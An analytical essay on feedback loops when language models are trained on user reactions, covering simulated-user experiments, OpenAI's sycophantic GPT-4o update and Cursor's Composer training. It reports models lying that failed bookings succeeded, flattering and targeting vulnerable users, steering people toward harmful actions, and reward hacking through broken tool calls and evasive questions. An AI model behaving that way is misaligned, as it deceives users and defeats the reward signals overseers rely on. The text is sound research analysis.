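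In the theoretical work on curated data, including a large share of data that users had not selected kept the model close to its starting point. The results probably differ because of what the added data covered. In the theoretical work, it contained the same kinds of output that users were choosing among. The safety datasets contained other people's requests, so a model could learn to be cautious about those and still encourage the simulated gamblers.

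The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tested four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the filter missed subtler steering, although its instructions for booking explained that users could not see errors. After filtered training, the booking model no longer claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead it tried to talk users out of booking, for example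 by asking whether they were sure about New York in that weather. This behavior also earned high ratings and was harder to detect, so training reinforced it.

None of these experiments involved real people, but Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent paper by Wen and colleagues that includes a user study. It found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead hired annotators about factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower, and a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so the study supports the finding about deception but not the one about targeting.

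### A small model that learns every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines which reactions a model should learn from. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kongsilp also designed most of the simulated users, though the code and data are public. The experiments use small versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models' own weights stay frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the model's calculations. The model attempts 30 tasks a day. Each night a program trains the adapter on the attempts that a judge accepted, along with some recent lessons from earlier nights. Kongsilp ran 127 such "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year.

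Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online store. The model receives a request, searches, and either buys a product or runs out of steps. The simulated shopper then reacts. A regular exam on 50 other requests scores how well the model's purchases match them, from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores after 14 days with a shopper who reacts plainly to the outcome. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13 before any learning.

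| Judge | How it decided which attempts became lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Whether the shopper had approved, read without error | 42 |
| Reader of reactions | A separate frozen model read the shopper's words | 40 |
| Self-judging | The model reviewed its own attempt | 27 |
| Self-judging with feedback | The same, with the shopper's words added | 23 |
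| No learning | None | 14 |

The self-judging models first improved almost as fast as those that learned from the true outcome. After a week they averaged 55, or 45 with the shopper's words, and then all of them declined. Kongsilp followed five self-judging lives with feedback for a year. They peaked at about 52 around day 6, returned to near their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three at zero. One comparison life that learned from the true outcome still scored 61 after a year. None of the four adapter designs prevented the decline, though some were intended to protect earlier learning.

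The cause of the decline is less clear. Self-judging lives took 17–47% of their lessons from failed attempts, but among them the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score. Unlike in the lives that learned from the true outcome, the model also tried again when a judge rejected an attempt, and successful second attempts became extra training material. Kongsilp did not test this difference separately.

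The behavior the models learned was also simple. Before training, they bought something on 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, they did so on 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. A "collapsed" model had mostly stopped buying. The results may not carry over to tasks that require more judgement.

### Politeness as a training signal

The next experiments used a simulated shopper that reacted more like a person, with vague replies, silence, and polite remarks when giving up, and the reader of reactions did much worse. Scores in three of five lives fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. In the lives that collapsed, the reader had mistaken one to three polite remarks for approval. For example, it gave full marks to an attempt in which the shopper asked for loafers,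 the model bought nothing, and the shopper left after writing "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions from the earlier lives, the old version had classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 1.0% for the new one. This comparison favours the new version, whose labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the remark about the loafers. In the live experiment, four of five lives reached 53–60 by day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

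The four surviving lives then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They took in about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for lives that learned from the true outcome. This shortage of lessons may explain the decline, although lives with even fewer lessons had held their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Limiting a true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help settle this, but Kongsilp leaves that test for later work.

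Kongsilp pooled the 97 two-week WebShop lives that had learned at least one lesson. Lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Without the lives that learned from the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. Suppose a judge accepts half of all successes and 5% of all failures, and the model attempts 30 tasks a day. The judge is equally accurate in every row of this table:

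| Model's success rate | Successful lessons a day | Failed lessons a day | Failures among lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 20% | 3 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 1.4 | 66% |

A decline in skill therefore makes the next night's lessons worse, which lowers skill further. An improvement has the opposite effect. The users never change in this feedback loop, and a few early lessons can determine its direction.

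The first night is a better test of cause and effect because all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used some version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that life had never learned anything. Chance determined much of what happened on the first night, so differences in skill can't easily explain this gap.

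### Customers who thank the agent for failing

The shopper in WebShop always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer cannot see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. The agent practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three lives for each combination of judge and model size.

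In this test, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and said the result was perfect, although the agent had not completed the task. The reader had correctly interpreted the customer as satisfied, but the customer was mistaken. Before any training, the reader approved 30% of the agent's failed airline conversations and only 6% of the successful ones. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the company's rules, and a customer is more likely to thank an agent who agrees. That probably explains part of why the reader approved failures at a higher rate.

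The larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4% of tasks when it learned from customers' reactions, and to 13% when it learned from the true outcome. With three lives each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clear only on airline tasks, where the models that learned from the true outcome finished at 35% and those that learned from reactions finished at 2%. About three quarters of the true-outcome lessons came from airline conversations, so those models may have improved on airline tasks at the expense of retail and telecom (they never practised telecom).

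The booking agent in the experiment by Williams and colleagues exploited the same blind spot. The user could not see that a tool call had failed, and training reinforced lies about it. In Kongsilp's experiment, training reinforced failure without the agent having to lie. The shared mechanism is more credible because the two experiments used different models, training methods and simulated customers. Developers cannot solve this by interpreting feedback better, because the customer does not have the missing information.

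### One round on real conversations

Experiments with real people's reactions have reported better results, but they trained on recorded data for a single cycle. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail, in 26.5% of their messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

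Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction has two versions. In one, a Llama model rewrites an answer using the user's next message, and training favours the rewrite over the original answer. In the other, the model produces 64 answers to a request, and a reward model ranks them using a description of the user drawn from earlier conversations. Ten participants compared the trained models with the original model on 50 answers each and preferred the two trained versions 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

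It is less certain how much of this came from the users. OpenAI's o3 model also compared the answers with ChatGPT's originals, and chose the untrained Llama model's answers 32.5% of the time and those of the two trained versions 52.0% and 51.3% of the time. Training on the same requests with a general reward model, which ignored who the user was, raised the share to 47.9%, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on knowing the user. When Jin and colleagues trained on rewrites without filtering out poor ones, the improvement was about 2.5 points instead of 23. The filter used a reward model that did not learn from these conversations. It worked better than the filters in the simulated therapy sessions, possibly because WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests, where what the user wants and what is good for them seldom conflict.

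Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so the users' recorded follow-up messages respond to answers that are no longer in the data. Training on these messages can teach a model what people tend to ask for next, but the users were not reacting to the model being trained.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for ranking the product the customer had bought near the top of its list. They then trained it to bring its word probabilities closer to those of a copy that was given the customer's next message. After training, the purchased product came first in 42% of test sessions, up from 27%. The share of answers that dealt with the customer's later complaint rose from about 55% to 60%, as judged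 by another language model.

A purchase is better evidence than thanks, because people rarely buy something out of politeness, but it still depends on the system. The customers in the logs had bought products after seeing the deployed agent's recommendations, so the new model probably learned in part to predict the old agent's influence. In the terms of performative prediction, the purchase contains both a stable signal and feedback, and an offline test cannot separate them. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as suited to regular updates, but they did not release the trained model and collect new reactions.

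The result of a single round can mislead. In Kongsilp's six-day pilot, a self-judging model's score rose from 13 to 34 after the first night's round but had fallen to 9 by day 6. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues saw a decline, but their experiments could not have revealed one.

### Settling, divergence and steering

Williams and colleagues trained until ratings levelled off. Theory predicts similar settling when a model's influence on its data is limited, but some of the levelling off came from their training schedule, which made updates smaller by cutting the learning rate 10% every round. After ten rounds, the rate was about a third of its original value.

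Kongsilp's year-long lives are a better test because the learning rate did not shrink in this way. The life that learned from the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 for most of the year. Most of the self-judging lives also settled, at or near zero. The lives with the misled reader started from nearly the same point, but two ended above 50 and three near zero. The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues describes a single end point that does not depend on the start, but these lives behaved more like the image generators of Wei and colleagues, where an early lead decided which kind of picture took over. Two weeks was too short to show that a model had settled, since four lives that looked stable on day 14 had lost most of their gains by day 60.

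Targeting shows that two people with the same problem can receive opposite advice from the same weights, even if they differ only in favourite colour. But each simulated person in that experiment had one conversation, so it could not show a gap growing over time. In Kongsilp's experiments, the models themselves diverged. If every phone trained its own adapter overnight, two owners could start with identical assistants and, because of a few polite remarks in the first week, end up with one that works and one that does not. A central developer who pools everyone's data would avoid that particular risk.

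Action advice tests the steering incentive most directly, because the user's decision affected later ratings in the conversation. The model learned to increase the chance that the user would take the harmful action, as the theory predicts for a system rewarded for later outcomes. But the reward covered only two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase, which they attribute to a weak training method. In therapy talk, the steering incentive was unnecessary because encouragement was rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviors feedback gaming, meaning that the model exploits flaws in how people rate answers. They distinguish it from tampering, in which a system changes people's preferences more deeply and lastingly, and do not claim to have shown tampering.

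These experiments could not have shown a feedback loop between users and the model, because the simulated users' rules for rating never change. A simulated gambler rates an answer and does not return. A real gambler might lose money on the advice and rate the next answer lower, which would correct the model over several rounds. Or they might come to depend on the assistant and rate the next answer higher, which would push the model further toward giving such advice.

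Simulated reactions also have the weaknesses of the models that write them. To train his reader, Kongsilp had Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, write examples of difficult reactions and then label them. It labelled about half of its own polite complaints and half of its own sarcastic remarks as approval. His simulated shopper praised exactly right purchases 40% of the time, whereas praise made up about one in eighty messages from the real users in WildChat. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an assistant learning only from clear praise would get far fewer lessons from real users than from the simulation. Williams and colleagues likewise chose the 2% share of gameable users. Estimating the real share would require knowing which people reward advice that later harms them, and a log of ratings does not record what happened afterwards.

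## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model flattered people. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, the second dated 2 May. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

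### How OpenAI built and tested an update

Each major update of GPT-4o involved new post-training. Staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data, among other things. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers trained many versions in slightly different ways, and the few with the best intelligence and safety scores went on to a live test.

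OpenAI describes several kinds of check before a release. Automated tests scored mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users received it in an A/B test. None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

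### A new reward signal, and a weaker old one

OpenAI's two posts differ on how new the reward signal from users' ratings was. OpenAI calls the signal additional in the second post, but in the first it describes such ratings as a normal part of teaching its models. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in training in some other way, but it doesn't explain this in either post.

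OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it, because training responds to the total reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. They compare the agreeing and the correcting answers that the model would have given before this training. Agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average of e^(pressure × reward), where pressure measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. If all flattering answers earn one reward and all candid answers another, the condition reduces to

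new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(pressure × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for flattery minus the reward for candour. OpenAI's posts give no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the model flatters in 30% of its answers before reinforcement learning, the pressure is 2, and the reward gap under the old recipe is −0.4. Suppose also that three changes to the recipe each raise the gap by 0.2.

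| Recipe | Reward gap | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | −0.4 | 16% |
| With any one change | −0.2 | 22% |
| With any two changes | 0 | 30% |
| With all three changes | +0.2 | 39% |

Staff who tested each change alone would see flattery rise by 6 points, but the combined model flatters 23 points more often than the old one. Training that used to reduce flattery now increases it. OpenAI's early assessment suggests that changes that each looked beneficial may together have made the model more flattering, and this is one way that could have happened.

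Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the change can depend on how strong the pressure is. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate, even if corrections earn more on average. Training of this kind also needs some existing flattery to amplify. In the example, a model that started with 1% flattering answers would end at only 1.5% with all three changes.

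A model's starting tendency toward sycophancy may therefore matter more than the ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, at each stage of training. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after a further training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

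Yang and colleagues studied one pass through training, not an update that used ratings from a live product, so their result does not rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause. It is consistent with OpenAI's statement that user feedback was "likely amplifying" a shift. It also suggests that one model's tone could pass to the next without any user ratings, because OpenAI's example answers come partly from existing models.

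Researchers have measured only a mild preference for agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed a public dataset of human judgements from Anthropic and found that people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, all else equal. No single feature of an answer changed its chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three such datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Heavy training on even a weak preference can still shift a model's behaviour.

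### The candidate called HH

The version that did best in the live test was called HH inside OpenAI. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried it and objected. OpenAI's posts and the newspaper's account overlap on much of this, but the most specific details come from employees the newspaper does not name.

| Point | OpenAI's posts | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
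| Live test | Users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily (four employees) |
| Testers' objection | Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language (a member of Model Behavior) |
| Was sycophancy raised? | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |
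| Main cause | Several changes in combination, in an early assessment | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked (no source named) |
| Restored version | An earlier one with more balanced behaviour | GG, released in late March (no source named) |

The accounts conflict most on whether anyone raised sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed it in a chat channel but did not record it as a test result. A company needs a better test in either case, but it also needs a different rule for launch decisions if it noticed the problem and launched anyway.

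OpenAI says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now says that was the wrong decision.

The return rate is a weaker sign of quality than it looks. If OpenAI assigned users at random, as A/B tests usually do, HH caused the additional visits, but the test does not show why people came back. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people also return to someone who praises them, so selecting versions by return rate introduces the steering incentive.

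When everyone received HH, OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. The contrast with the live test has at least two possible explanations. First, a test average can hide a minority. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time hated the new tone, the average would barely move, but five million people would have reason to complain. Second, opinions can change with exposure. The hospital cook might enjoy the first answer that calls her spice business brilliant but distrust the tenth. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

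### Training, memory and the release decision

Training on ratings is the leading suspected cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries present it as the cause, whereas OpenAI calls it one of several changes that may have contributed. Comparing the updated model with one trained the same way but without the ratings would settle the question, but neither account mentions such a comparison.

Memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. ChatGPT also began using past conversations that month, so a change that a person noticed in late April may have come from either that feature or the model update.

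OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence to release the candidate to everyone as it had used to train it. If users like flattery, they rate it highly, and a flattering model also does well in the live test. The test therefore could not independently check the ratings. The testers' judgement was more independent, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

### Why OpenAI went back to a version it had also criticized

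By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the negative impact. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back first. It also cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who said that prompting alone cannot easily undo sycophancy once it is embedded in the weights. His remark is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a new prompt can soften a tendency without removing it.

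The restored version, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They explain that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

That choice arose because a version is a single set of weights, so OpenAI could not keep the March version's mathematical ability and drop its tone without another round of training. On that Sunday in April, it could keep HH, return to GG, or return to an older, less capable version.

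The March tone could also have affected later rounds. Once GG was back in place, users were rating its answers, and new candidates would normally have been A/B tested against it. A version that flattered slightly less than GG would have looked like an improvement, and one that flattered slightly more like a small change.

This is path dependence over weeks and months. It does not contradict the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, which assumes many rounds of the same procedure, because OpenAI changed its procedure after one bad round. But people use the assistant in the meantime. GG was the default again that spring, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These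 cases do not establish how much any one version contributed.

### One round, compared with the theory

The update is good evidence for one part of the amplification prediction, that a preference many users share on average can become stronger in the model's behaviour. In the recommender models, by contrast, each user's own leaning grows. The update gave the same weights to people who enjoy praise and people who can't stand it, so, apart from any effect of memory, it moved everyone's assistant in the same direction instead of making them diverge.

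The episode doesn't show whether the feedback loop would have settled. If Altman was right about the last couple of updates, those in March and April changed the model in the same direction, but two changes are too few to show whether a third would have been smaller.

The update was an overshoot only relative to what OpenAI wanted. In the simple retraining models with moderate positive feedback, each round moves closer to the resting point without passing it. HH may have been moving toward an even more flattering resting point, as in Ferbach and colleagues' calculation. Public complaints interrupted the process, and the formulas include nothing like them.

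OpenAI's first planned remedy was to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This addresses praise that pleases users at first and annoys them later, but it would also give the model an incentive to change what satisfies them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a drift that did continue over several versions. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. The habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training, in which later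 training can reuse answers that earlier models wrote. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026.

The goblins apparently did not come from users' approval, so the case is not a loop between users and the assistant, but it shows that a small reward in one part of a product can affect the whole model and persist across releases. Goblins in metaphors annoy few people, and the goblin drift lasted for months, whereas OpenAI began to reverse the April update within days.

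### What OpenAI has said about feedback since

OpenAI still trains on information that users provide or generate, which its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists among the model's training data along with public web pages and material from partners. OpenAI did not say in either of its 2025 posts whether it dropped the thumbs signal from later reward mixtures. In the first post, it planned only to revise how it collects and uses feedback.

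The 2026 system cards also describe a use of feedback that relies less on approval. OpenAI collects conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors and tests new models on them. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a grading model with web access looked for false claims in the new answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a measure of whether the model repeats the error that a user reported, and finds that Astra does so significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Users only have to flag a possible mistake, and their approval does not determine whether an answer is wrong. The method cannot find errors that users fail to notice, such as those that Kongsilp's simulated customers missed.

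In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Three months later, its *GPT-5 System Card* claimed significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages designed to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

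Measuring sycophancy during A/B tests addresses the gap of April 2025, when the live test recorded whether people liked the model but did not adequately measure whether it flattered them. According to the commentary, subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but training against the visible kind may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, which would be more dangerous. A fall in measured sycophancy could mean either less flattery or subtler flattery unless the test also detects the subtle kind.

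Later system cards report a related trait, emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the assistant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test conversations for it in October 2025. By 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who respond to the model, so that a problem can develop over a long exchange. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses in its live experiments, and said that after launch it would investigate the disparities between the two kinds of testing. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance.

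Simulated conversations are closer to real use than fixed messages, but OpenAI deliberately makes them difficult, so their scores do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The conversations may also miss selective flattery like that seen in Williams and colleagues' models, unless they include notes such as the one recording that the cook dislikes discouragement.

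## Cursor's coding model, retrained every few hours

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came months apart, and it took public complaints to establish that one had gone wrong. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its own models on users' reactions several times a day. Its posts are the most detailed public account of a language model in such a fast feedback loop, but the figures come from the company and no outsider appears to have checked them.

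### The Tab model and the value of showing nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next in a file and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on the suggestions people accept and reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so it also has to learn when to show nothing.

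In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward makes no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

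Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The calculation is correct only for on-policy data, meaning suggestions made by the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next step. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting that data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, the 22 rounds needed in theory to shrink a gap to a tenth of its size under strong feedback would take less than two days.

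The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended the Tab method to it.

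Each cycle begins when Cursor serves users a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it and converts their reactions into rewards. Cursor then uses these rewards to adjust all the weights, producing a new checkpoint. It tests this checkpoint's coding ability, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

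Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model must already be good to learn from user feedback, because people won't use a bad one. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on more code and then on large numbers of simulated tasks. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which shows precisely what works. With a real request, it gets only one attempt, and the customer receives the result even if it is bad.

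Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating the computer on which Composer runs its commands is much easier than simulating the user directing the model. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and behave differently. Training on real use avoids both problems.

The short cycle matters because it keeps the data on-policy. Suppose users complain that Composer's explanations are too long, and an update shortens them. A second update on the same complaints shortens them again, even if users of the new version are content, and a third may remove explanations that people need. Fresh data would show that the complaints had stopped. Jackson and colleagues say one reason to avoid old data is that it can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The recommender models suggest that more frequent updates speed up drift, but here they also speed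 up correction of mistakes that users notice and react to.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the size of the test or the margins of error. If 10% of answers had drawn a dissatisfied reply and the change is relative, the new rate would be about 9.7%. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages could come from the shorter wait.

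The figure for lasting edits is also flawed because it can rise when a model does less. For example, if users keep 90% of the edits on 60 easy tasks and 50% of those on 40 risky ones, they keep 74 edits out of 100. If the model stops editing on half of the risky tasks, they keep 64 out of 80. The rate rises from 74% to 80%, but users end up with fewer working edits. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

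### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking means earning a high score, or escaping a low one, without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer, both caused by a flaw in how Cursor's software handled tasks the model had not really attempted.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. A malformed command reveals little about the quality of the code, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. Those examples could therefore never receive a negative reward, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

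Jackson and colleagues describe these broken calls as deliberate, but the arithmetic of training is enough to produce them. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a proper attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2% of the time. Proper attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less likely, while it neither rewards nor penalizes broken calls. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls gain whatever proper attempts lose. If each round halves the odds of a proper attempt, broken calls make up more than half of the responses after six rounds.

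Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a good result scores 1 and a bad one −1, a proper attempt with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6. That is worse than the 0 a broken call scored when it was discarded, but better than the −1 it scores now. Cursor does not say how it discovered the exploit or how long it lasted.

The second exploit was harder to recognize because the behaviour was partly desirable. Some of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to respond to risky tasks with clarifying questions. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any one of these questions could look sensible. The pattern was visible only in the steep fall in the share of responses that contained edits.

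The Tab reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but it didn't cause a collapse because showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk of Composer's reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing. They don't explain the quirk, but scoring edits against a moving average could have that effect. Suppose the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and the software scores each edit against the average success of recent edits, while a question scores 0. The first average is 50%, so the model learns to ask a question on every task where an edit is less likely than that to succeed. Its remaining edits succeed 75% of the time, which becomes the new average, so half of them now have an expected score below zero. The table compares this with a fixed threshold like Tab's.

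| Round | Tasks edited, fixed threshold of 25% | Tasks edited, threshold at the recent average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 75% | 6% |

At five hours each, the four rounds would take less than a day. Real updates change a model more gradually, but an exploit can have more than 30 chances to grow in a week at Cursor, compared with one between two GPT-4o releases. Cursor caught this exploit by monitoring the rate of edits and then changed the reward function.

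The same difficulty can arise wherever a system learns only from reactions to what it does. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an experimental agent that watches a person's activity on their computer and offers help without being asked. Coco learns from whether the person accepts or rejects the help. If it learned only from these reactions, it could come to offer help less often and so receive less and less feedback. Its designers therefore added a second signal, based on what the person does next, to identify moments when help might have been useful.

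### Do real users make exploits harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in training on real use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, but real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report".

Neither of Cursor's cases shows users doing this. A programmer who wanted an edit and got a question may well have been annoyed, but this did not lead to a penalty strong enough to stop the behaviour. The exploits worked by keeping failures out of the score, so more demanding users would not have helped. In the second case, Cursor's staff intervened after they saw the editing rate fall.

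Simulated training also has more protection against reward hacking than the argument implies. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as much synthetic data as its predecessor. When it released the model in May 2026, it acknowledged that the synthetic tasks had made the model more prone to reward hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company found and diagnosed those problems with automated monitoring tools. Staff can look for cheating in either setting if they record something other than the reward.

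The argument is most convincing for failures that users can see. If Composer reported that a program worked when it crashed on opening, the programmer would find out within minutes and complain. The argument is weaker for hidden faults, such as a security hole or code that will be difficult to change next year. A user may keep such an edit and be pleased with it, much as Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent that had not completed their requests. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward improves the model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and a reward hack violates that condition.

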